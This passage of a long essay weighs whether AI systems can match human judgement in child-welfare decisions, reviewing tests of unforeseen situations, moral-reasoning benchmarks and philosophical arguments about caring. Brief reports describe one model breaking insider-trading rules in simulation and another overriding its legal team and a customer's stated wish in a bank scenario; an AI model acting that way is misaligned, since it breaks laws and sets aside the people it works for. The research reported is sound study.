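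They have since changed their position. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they separate payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgement, which is noticing that there is something to start or improve. Opportunity judgement is closer to extending a list. In their model, a worker improves a design round by round, finds another improvement each time with probability *γ*, and stops when she cannot find one. If each improvement is worth *M*, the whole process is worth

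*γM* / (1 − *γ*).

Raising *γ* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases this from 4*M* to 9*M*, so being slightly better at spotting opportunities makes a large difference. They now write that generative AI "provides aspects of both types of judgment". In a magazine article from the same year, *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, they add that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgement are scarce.

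### How well people handle surprises

*The New Division of Labor*, a chapter of *Prediction Machines*, begins by saying that humans and machines both have failings. It mentions an old experiment in which people predict the next letter in a random series of Xs and Os. If 60 percent of the letters are Xs, always guessing X will be right 60 percent of the time. People tend instead to guess X about 60 percent of the time, which makes them right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. They do badly even though there are only two possible outcomes and both are known.

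People are also slow to look beyond their first idea. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) reviews research on this, including a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and let them test other sets of three. Many guessed that the rule was to add two, tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and became confident that they were right. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A single test of 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow.

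In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, and asked how often each was to blame. Some people saw a version with several major causes missing. They should have moved the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they moved much too little of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, so even human experts did not reliably sense that something was missing.

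Organisations have a further problem, because what one person has not foreseen may be well known to a colleague. Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, writes that investigations of space shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks often find that someone working on the project knew the key fact. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had warned that cold weather might stop its rubber seals from working, but the warning did not reach the most senior people who approved the launch. Humans were in charge of that decision, so human control did not prevent the failure.

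In a project called "Beat the Machine", the researcher Panos Ipeirotis studied how well people could find the blind spots of a predictive model. The NYU Center for Data Science, which describes the project, considers people much better than machine learning systems at telling where blind spots might be. This gives people an advantage over a model that can only classify what it receives, but it is less clear whether they have the same advantage over a system that can look for blind spots itself. Pilditch argued in 2024 that deep uncertainty limits both people and AI, and that nobody had positive evidence of AI doing better than people, though he thought such an improvement quite feasible.

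### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the best-known recent test of how AI copes with unfamiliar situations. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players can press a few keys or click on a cell, but they get no instructions and aren't told the goal. They have to experiment to work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The score depends on how many actions they take compared with human players, so acting at random scores badly.

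The designers tried hard to make each game new. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing video games. They also checked whether a single program that solved two of their games could be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

In March 2026, people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading AI systems scored under 1 percent. The designers wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan. In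 November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The two setups differ mostly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup used in September also preserved its earlier reasoning. Human players remember their earlier reasoning too, so it is reasonable to compare the adapted score with theirs. Models other than OpenAI's have also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of a separate competition, for open-source programs that can run offline, scored 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

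Training on similar games could explain part of the rise. The designers suspect this happened with their two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours in those puzzles, although nobody had told it the code. A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, which would make the hidden ones more familiar.

The designers say the test requires players to navigate "unknown unknowns", which is partly right. A rule the designer knows can still be an unknown unknown for a player who hasn't thought of it. But the player knows that the game has hidden rules and a way to win, so she knows there is something to discover. Nobody tells the hotline worker that today's call has an explanation she hasn't considered, and she may stop at "neglect" without realising there was anything left to find.

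As with the frame problem, a better test would hide the surprise among routine cases. Samothrakis and colleagues suggest changing the rules in the middle of a chess game so that the rook moves like a bishop. But a tester still has to think of that change, and nobody can write a test question about something nobody has conceived of. A tester could instead use a past event that astonished everyone, provided it happened after the model's training ended. The tester would give the model the information available just before the event and see whether it raised the possibility. People would have to take the same test for the comparison to mean much.

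### New ideas in mathematics and cryptography

AI systems have also had ideas that no person had. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys and took 60 hours to find. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years and knew that an unknown attack might exist, but they had not identified this one.

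In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and the best known method had brought it down to about 2.37. An exponent of 2.25 was therefore within the range researchers already considered possible, but they had not foreseen the method that achieves it.

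These results refute the claim that a computer can only choose among ideas that people have already had. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a stricter standard. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds increasingly hard to predict but can learn to understand by studying earlier ones. A television showing static fails because a viewer who has learned what static is like has nothing more to learn from it. AlphaGo passes within the game of Go because it kept finding winning strategies that surprised professionals and that they could learn from. Hughes and colleagues thought in 2024 that general models did not yet meet the standard. A few impressive discoveries do not show that a system could keep making them indefinitely.

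Both discoveries also came from work on problems with a clear test of success. An attack either works or fails, and a computer can check a proof, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas for each good one. The worker could check the idea of the dog just as easily, by asking someone to look behind the building. But she cannot send someone to check a thousand ideas, so she needs a good one among the first few. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the model's performance impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and better results where answers can be verified.

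### Driverless cars on a closed freeway

Samothrakis and colleagues cited slow progress on self-driving cars as a sign that the world contains too many unknown unknowns for statistical AI. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Fortune gives this account in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), along with Waymo's finding that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June.

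The closure was probably foreseeable, since roadworks and police roadblocks are among the first things anyone would list when designing a driverless car. The cars seem to have failed to recognise it or to respond properly, which is an ordinary but worrying defect. A human driver would normally understand that a row of patrol cars across the road was there to close it.

The crash figure covers all kinds of driving, so it does not isolate unforeseen situations either. It does show that any surprises the cars met over 270 million miles were not frequent or harmful enough to cancel their advantage. A passenger who wants to avoid injury should care more about this overall figure than about which driver handles the strangest events better.

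Several cars made the same mistake, which points to a risk that an average error rate can hide. Suppose ten human drivers each have a one-in-ten chance of misreading a closure. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will misread it only once in ten billion times. Ten cars running the same software in the same conditions might all misread it one time in ten. Human mistakes are not fully independent, since drivers follow each other, but people differ in what they have seen and what occurs to them.

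As with information, a second decision maker therefore adds little if her list of possibilities overlaps with the first one's. If the hotline's language model has considered neglect, lack of money and illness, a worker who considers the same three would also miss the dog. A colleague who once hid a stray from her own parents might think of it, and so might a different model.

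## How well language models reason about moral cases

Even if the worker finds out about the dog, she still has to decide what to do about a boy who gives away his breakfast and a mother who left him alone for a night, while other families wait for a visit. The usual argument for human oversight includes the claim that algorithms cannot reason about moral questions like this. Researchers have tested that claim dozens of times on language models, with conflicting results. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* explains that the results conflict partly because the tests define moral competence in different ways.

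### Good answers and good reasons

Moral performance means producing morally acceptable answers or actions, while moral competence means producing them because one has identified and weighed the morally relevant considerations. Suppose a hotline receives a report that a hungry six-year-old boy was left alone at night, and two language models both recommend visiting him. The first recommends it because a child that age is in danger alone at night, and the second because stories about hungry children and hotlines in its training data usually end with a visit. Only the first model is likely to change its answer on learning that a neighbour sat with him all night.

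In the Nature paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model's good moral answers may only imitate moral reasoning. This is hard to rule out because, according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind an answer resembles the reasoning in it.

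Haas and colleagues argue that even an agency that only wants good answers has reason to care whether they are imitations, because competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across large numbers of cases. Nobody can test every case in advance, and a model that relies on remembered answers will eventually be given a case that none of them fits.

UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes three proposed ways to test how well language models reason about moral cases. The first is to write questions that models cannot have seen, since they have in effect memorised the standard dilemmas and the experts' commentary on them. The second is to put the same case in different words and formats. In one experiment, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. The third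 is to change the facts of a case, including some that matter morally and some that do not. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes a form of cross-examination. The tester identifies the type of argument a model has used and asks the standard critical questions about each step, on the theory that a model that only imitates reasoning will answer them poorly. A model trained on many philosophical discussions might imitate the answers too. But if it keeps answering well in new cases, and changes its answers only when something relevant changes, it must be responding to the relevant features somehow. It is then hard to say what makes its reasoning an imitation, unless competence also requires caring about the outcome.

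Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the Nature paper, does not believe current AI systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might, so his doubt is empirical.

### People prefer the machine's answers

The earliest of these experiments measured only performance. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without telling them which was which. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When asked to pick out GPT-4's answers, they did better than chance, possibly because those answers were noticeably better.

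In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher. Style may have helped the model, since people tend to like fluent and balanced prose. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a similar comparison on twenty of the column's dilemmas, in which GPT-4 was given one of Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style would not decide the result.

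Even with style removed, such ratings measure which advice people like. A reader who misses the most important fact in a case will not lower an answer's rating for missing it too.

### Finding what matters in a messy story

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used pre-packaged cases. The writer of such a case has already left out irrelevant details, such as the weather or the colour of someone's jumper, and has chosen words like "steal" or "lie" that make clear what is at stake. This leaves the model little to do in noticing what is morally relevant.

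Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens without that help. They asked people and six language models to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Other people then compared the answers in pairs, without being experts themselves. The researchers turned these comparisons into a score *β* for each system, where system *i* beats system *j* with probability

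1 / (1 + exp(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)),

and the score for ordinary people is zero.

The first experiment used twelve published cases and 590 assessors. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o did best at this, with a *β* of 0.33, which means its answer would beat the human one about 58 percent of the time.

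For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new cases that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three models were now significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a 41 percent chance of beating the human answer (*β* = −0.35). GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. None of the models was significantly worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

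Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, though a 41 percent chance of winning is not far below even. The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. Still, the result fits the worry about imitation, since some models reasoned well about features that someone had pointed out to them but did worse when they had to find those features themselves. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experiment provides little evidence about current ones.

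### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to grade moral reasoning against written criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria for 1,000 cases, with at least 20 for each case. A criterion might be that the answer mentions a particular person's interests, or that it explains how two considerations bear on each other. Criteria that a good answer should meet have weights from 1 to 3, and those describing something it should avoid have weights from −1 to −3.

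Suppose a case had only three criteria, with weights of 3, 2 and −3. An answer that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 percent. Another language model marks the answers, and its decisions agree fairly well with those of human experts.

Chiu and colleagues mostly graded the models' "thinking traces", which are the text a model produces before its final answer, or a summary of that text. On average, the traces of 14 models met 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations against each other. In one case about an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify that pupils who relied on the tutor might think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. The scores barely correlated with the models' results in mathematics or programming.

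Nobody can meet 20 or more criteria in a short answer, so a score of 48 percent is better than it sounds. To check their rubrics, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. Even these answers averaged only 0.53 for one conclusion and 0.55 for the other, where 1 is perfect. The closeness of the two averages is good evidence that the rubrics do not favour one conclusion.

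### Distraction, wording and bias

A competent reasoner should ignore details irrelevant to the case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) added short stories or pictures to moral dilemmas. They chose ten emotionally positive, ten neutral and ten negative distractors of each kind, and left out stories with a moral lesson and extreme material, such as a picture of a nuclear explosion. The distractors could shift the models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even when the right answer was fairly clear.

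Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements did not hold.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested language models for known human biases. People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, and the models showed this bias more strongly. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so a model could reverse its advice when the question changed from "Should I act?" to "Should I refrain?".

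These are serious faults in an adviser. If a model gives opposite advice about the boy depending on how the supervisor phrases the question, at least one of its answers did not follow from the facts of the case. But the faults do not show that the model fails to recognise those facts, because it may identify everything that matters and still give an answer that depends on something irrelevant.

### Models write the marking scheme

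The philosopher Seth Lazar took part in the 2025 experiments with messy cases and has since co-written two replies to the pessimists. In the first, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that *MoReBench* gave people and models different tasks. The philosophers had to write rubrics listing everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had to write an analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write rubrics too, and checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics these captured.

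On a sample of 100 cases, criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6 and 89.0 percent of the human content. The same models' ordinary analyses scored only 68 to 72 percent. The models could evidently identify considerations that they left out of their analyses, just as a good essay omits points its writer could have made.

Four much smaller models captured between 81.2 and 86.2 percent of the rubric criteria. Mistral 7B, which dates from 2023, captured 85.7 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can identify the considerations that matter. It could also mean that the test is too easy, because a long list that mentions harm, honesty, consent and everyone affected will match many of the criteria for almost any dilemma. Researchers could check this by marking each list against the rubric for a different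 case. If a list written about a chess tutor captured 70 percent of the criteria for an organ transplant, a score of 85 percent on the right case would be weak evidence that a model can identify what matters in that case.

The models did differ on the ordinary analyses, where the small ones scored only 54 to 58 percent. Selecting the most important considerations and building an argument from them seems to be the harder skill, and it is closer to what the hotline worker does.

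Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the human-written criteria broke *MoReBench*'s rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. After they had language models rewrite those criteria to be more general, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but making a criterion more general also makes it easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 percent on the new version, barely behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2 percent.

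*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that many tests measure whether a model shares human values when they are meant to measure whether it can apply a moral norm to a case. RIET Lab built a small test of how well models apply norms and gave it to twelve leading models. The models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of this was due to the required output format and the way the task was framed.

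Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further than Zhu and Lazar's paper, describing today's systems as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas. They accept that a model could write excellent criteria and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters.

### Stable lists of moral features

Lazar's second reply deals with that harder setting. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduces MORPH-1K, a test of 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 wrote to cover many kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. The researchers added noise to each case, using Shaw and colleagues' emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without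 the noise.

To compare two lists *A* and *B*, the researchers turned each feature into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They found the closest match in *B* for every feature *a* in *A* and averaged the results:

similarity = (1/|*A*|) Σₐ max_b cos(*a*, *b*),

where |*A*| is the number of features in *A*, and the cosine is 1 if two features have the same direction of meaning. Lists for unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.61, which served as a floor. Lists for the same case with and without noise averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The number of features often changed, but their content seemed to stay much the same. A tiny model with half a billion weights fell close to the floor or below it, so the measure can detect failure.

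Kilov and colleagues point out that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but does not prove it. A model that always left out the child's age would be perfectly stable. The average can also hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the boy's case. With noise, nine of them still have a match of 0.85, but the tenth, that he was alone all night, disappears, and its nearest match is only 0.60. The average is then

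(9 × 0.85 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.825,

which is comfortably above the floor, even though the model has lost the most important fact.

The result is also compatible with Shaw and colleagues' result. They measured judgements, while MORPH-1K measures lists of features, and a model can list the same features but weigh them differently after reading a sad story. The newer models also had more time to reason than many of the earlier ones. However, MORPH-1K makes it less plausible that irrelevant detail generally prevents current models from identifying what a case is about.

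### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

If a model weighs one wrong against another, its choices should be transitive. Someone who thinks lying is worse than stealing in a certain case, and stealing worse than breaking a promise, should also think lying is worse than breaking the promise. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity.

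The researchers used short descriptions of wrongs that violate seven principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. They had five models choose the worse wrong in each of the 21 possible pairs, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They did this for six sets of seven wrongs, from severe to mild, and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

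In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking when a probability of at least one half counted as a preference, but that number fell to 8 when the threshold was nine tenths. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the choices followed several rankings, with one picked at random each time, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

They present this as weak structure, though it is far from random. If a model decided all 21 pairs by tossing a coin, its choices would form a consistent ranking with probability

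7! / 2²¹ ≈ 0.0024,

or about once in 400 sets. But some of the consistency may have a trivial cause. A model that leaned towards whichever option came first could produce a tidy ranking that turned upside down when the researchers swapped the options, and one of Grok's rankings did almost exactly that. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the options changed the ranking or whether there was one.

The order in which two wrongs are presented should not change anyone's judgement of them. A ranking that differs between severe and mild wrongs is less of a problem, because particularists, who deny that moral considerations have fixed weights, would expect it.

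When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all its sets, four of the five models showed a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the ranking didn't match any of the model's individual sets. Studies that report only averages may therefore attribute to a model a moral outlook it never applies. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and whether reasoning would make them more consistent is unknown.

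### Choosing and acting

The hotline needs a system that can act well, not just argue well. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) had nine models make decisions in simulated dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals spill. The others involve selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and telling a bank customer how the bank uses personal data. Both options in each dilemma are defensible, so the researchers scored the models on consistency rather than on which option they chose.

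They wrote each scenario in five different wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran it 100 times in each version. A model's score combines four measures:

*C* = (*S* × *M* × *D* × max(0, *P*))^(1/4).

*S* measures whether the decision stays the same across wordings, and *M* measures whether it moves in one direction as the stakes rise. *D* measures whether the model decides firmly instead of splitting its choices evenly. *P* measures whether the model does what everyone involved agrees on, using extra versions in which they all agree.

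Average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. For eight of the nine models, changing the wording could shift how often the model chose an action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which nearly always chose the action under one wording and almost never under another. In the bank scenario, the same model consistently chose openness but was too firm. It insisted on giving the customer details from a document after the legal team had said the document contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

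Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that could have aligned values. Three scenarios are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the models did respond sensibly to some things that matter. In 22 of 27 combinations of model and scenario, *M* was at least 0.9, meaning that behaviour either changed steadily with the stakes or did not change. When the reasons on both sides of a dilemma are almost equal, a small nudge may be enough to change the decision. But a hotline that decided close cases by the caller's choice of words would treat similar families differently for no good reason.

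Even a technical setting can change what an agent does. Libert and colleagues tested seven models in another simulation, where an agent can profit from illegal insider trading. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 percent of runs at the lowest temperature and in 53.3 percent at a higher one. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature.

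DeepSeek's weights were the same at every temperature, and so was whatever it had learned about insider trading. What a model has learned about right and wrong does not determine how it acts, so a high score on written dilemmas is weak evidence of how it will behave when it has a task to finish. Kilov and colleagues accept that this applies to MORPH-1K. They expect skill at analysing written cases to help a model act well in practice, but they do not claim that it is enough.

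### People on the same measures

Humans would not score perfectly on these tests. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, the moral philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the five tasks. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

People's judgements also depend on how a case is framed. They are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they must push him in front of a trolley than if they can act from a distance. *A moral Turing test* reports the same pattern in two older models. The bail judges who became stricter after hearing about someone else's crime were reacting to a distraction, much like the models that read an emotional story.

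Circumstances can change what people do, too. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear someone apparently having a seizure. When students thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. When they thought four others could hear it too, only 31 percent did.

On some measures, people probably still do better. Cheung and colleagues tested people and models on the same dilemmas and found stronger biases in the models. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which human moral choices were transitive, but that research has to estimate each person's preferences from repeated answers, and averaging can make people, like models, look more consistent than they are. Libert and colleagues tested no people, so nobody knows how much human engineers' answers would vary across the five wordings of the chemical leak case.

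Even where the error rates are equal, a single model answering every call would be swayed by the same phrases each time, just as the driverless cars misread the same closure. However, an agency can run a model on five wordings of a call and pass the case to someone else if the answers disagree. It cannot check a worker this way, because the worker would remember the earlier wordings.

### What tests of moral reasoning can settle

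An agency could find out whether its workers or a model perform better by giving both enough of the same cases, including a simulated week at the hotline, at least where people agree on what counts as a good decision. The evidence so far suggests that language models can reason about moral cases to some extent, but it also gives good reason to doubt that the models tested could make such decisions reliably on their own.

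Tests can partly show how a model reaches its moral verdicts. If a model reverses its advice when "Case 1" becomes "(A)", it was not relying only on morally relevant considerations. Passing every such test would rule out the cruder kinds of imitation, but not every kind. Looking inside the model may eventually reveal more. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, researchers can already trace some causes of an answer in smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a moral verdict rests on the right considerations.

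Scores on these tests are irrelevant to whether a model has the standing to make the decision. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that current models lack moral competence in a stronger sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A model could give perfect advice about the boy without caring about him, and his mother could not hold the model accountable if the advice were wrong.

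## Having something at stake

Several critics of AI think that caring about the boy is part of what makes advice to his teacher good. They hold that a judgement about a child who spent the night alone has to come from someone who cares what happens to him, and that nothing matters to a machine. If good advice does not require caring, a system that does not care about the boy can still give it.

### Weizenbaum's therapist and Haugeland's remark

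In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. If someone typed that he was unhappy, ELIZA asked why he was unhappy. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum was appalled when a psychiatrist, Kenneth Colby, proposed giving such programs part of his profession's work. In a passage quoted by Datamuseum.dk, Weizenbaum wrote that he had thought a helper must share in the other person's experience of a problem and come to understand it largely through empathy.

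Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to certain human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person who grew up among other people. People often remember his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as an attack on the idea that machines could be intelligent, and it does contain the line "Man faces problems no machine could possibly be made to face". But in *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that the book puts no limit on how intelligent a computer could become.

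An alien intelligence may make unexpected mistakes about people, but it need not. A worker who has never gone hungry can learn what hunger does to a child. Weizenbaum's warning about wisdom was also more cautious than people tend to remember. He wrote that people ought not "now" to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, for the empirical reason that they do not "now" have any way to make computers wise.

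Weizenbaum's other objection was moral. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, a calculation that someone could program, from choosing, a product of judgement that can take emotions into account. He opposed therapy by machine even if it "cured" people. He replied to McCarthy that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what had to be given up for the cure. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. Better machines would not remove this objection, but the objection doesn't imply that a machine would choose badly. He also didn't think being human was enough. He wrote that many surgeons end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as things to cut and sew.

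The philosopher John Haugeland said in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, he reasoned that computers have no sense of self for an experience to enlarge or diminish. The notes include a story about Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out. His hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and he falls on his back. Seeing the moon in the sky, he is proud of having put it back. A current language model can explain why this is funny, but it has presumably never felt foolish, and Haugeland thought that kind of experience mattered.

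It is less clear why it should matter to someone who wants the story explained. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland contrasts his criticism of early language programs with the philosopher John Searle's. Searle argued that such programs would understand nothing even if they worked beautifully, whereas Haugeland tried to explain why they did not work. If the explanation was that they didn't care, later programs that do work are a problem for it. Either they care after all, or a program can handle language well without caring.

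### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed Haugeland's remark into a full theory in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what current AI systems do "reckoning". A reckoning system manipulates words, numbers, images or other representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but the system does not understand what they are about.

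Smith uses "judgement" for something more demanding than deciding a case that no rule settles. He defines it as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and appropriate to the situation. By "dispassionate" he means fair and open-minded, not indifferent. A system with judgement has to meet several conditions:

- It is directed at things in the world, and not only at its representations of them.
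- It can tell appearance from reality, and what is actual from what is merely possible or impossible.
- It defers to the world, so that when a representation and the world disagree, it takes the representation to be wrong.
- It takes itself to be a knower.
- It cares whether it is right, because something is at stake for it.

Smith uses a USB stick to illustrate the condition about being directed at the world, in a passage that Keer (2022) quotes in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in its drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so, and the file goes to the wrong one. A person might not notice the swap either, but she understands that "the stick in the drive" and "my stick" can be different things. Smith says the computer has no way to tell them apart.

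Similarly, suppose the hotline worker opens the wrong file because two boys at the school have the same name. The score program will give a number for whichever record it receives. The worker wants to know about the boy who came to school hungry, so if the file describes a ten-year-old with three sisters, she will realise it isn't his.

In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith imagines seeing his coffee cup leap two inches into the air by itself. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that an earthquake had started. Because impossible things don't happen, he would take the apparent impossibility as a sign of his own mistake and try to correct it. If the mistake lay in how he divides the world into objects and properties, which he calls his "registration scheme", he would have to replace the scheme. A worker does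 this when she realises that neither "neglect" nor "no concern" describes a mother who works nights because she cannot pay the rent otherwise.

Smith also explains why we leave children with adults. A child left in charge who let something terrible happen might protest, "But I did everything you said!" No set of instructions covers everything that matters, so we want someone who cares about what the instructions were meant to achieve.

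His argument can be set out like this:

1. To have judgement, a system must hold its representations answerable to the world.
2. It can do this only if it matters to the system whether it is right.
3. Nothing matters to present AI systems.
4. So present AI systems reckon but do not judge.
5. So people should not rely on them where a task requires judgement.

Smith does not restrict judgement to humans. He expected people to live alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures" and was criticising AI "as currently conceived", according to the abstract of his lecture in the University of Copenhagen's *Reckoning and Judgment*. But he denied that faster processors, more data and better algorithms would turn deep learning, the training of large neural networks, into intelligence equal to ours. This is an in-principle claim about one way of building machines, and he made it before language models became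 common. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, thinks it still holds, because today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

### Whether one must care in order to be right

Step 1 is persuasive, and the Allegheny software fault shows why. The program calculated with the false zeros, while the workers treated the family as the authority on its own circumstances.

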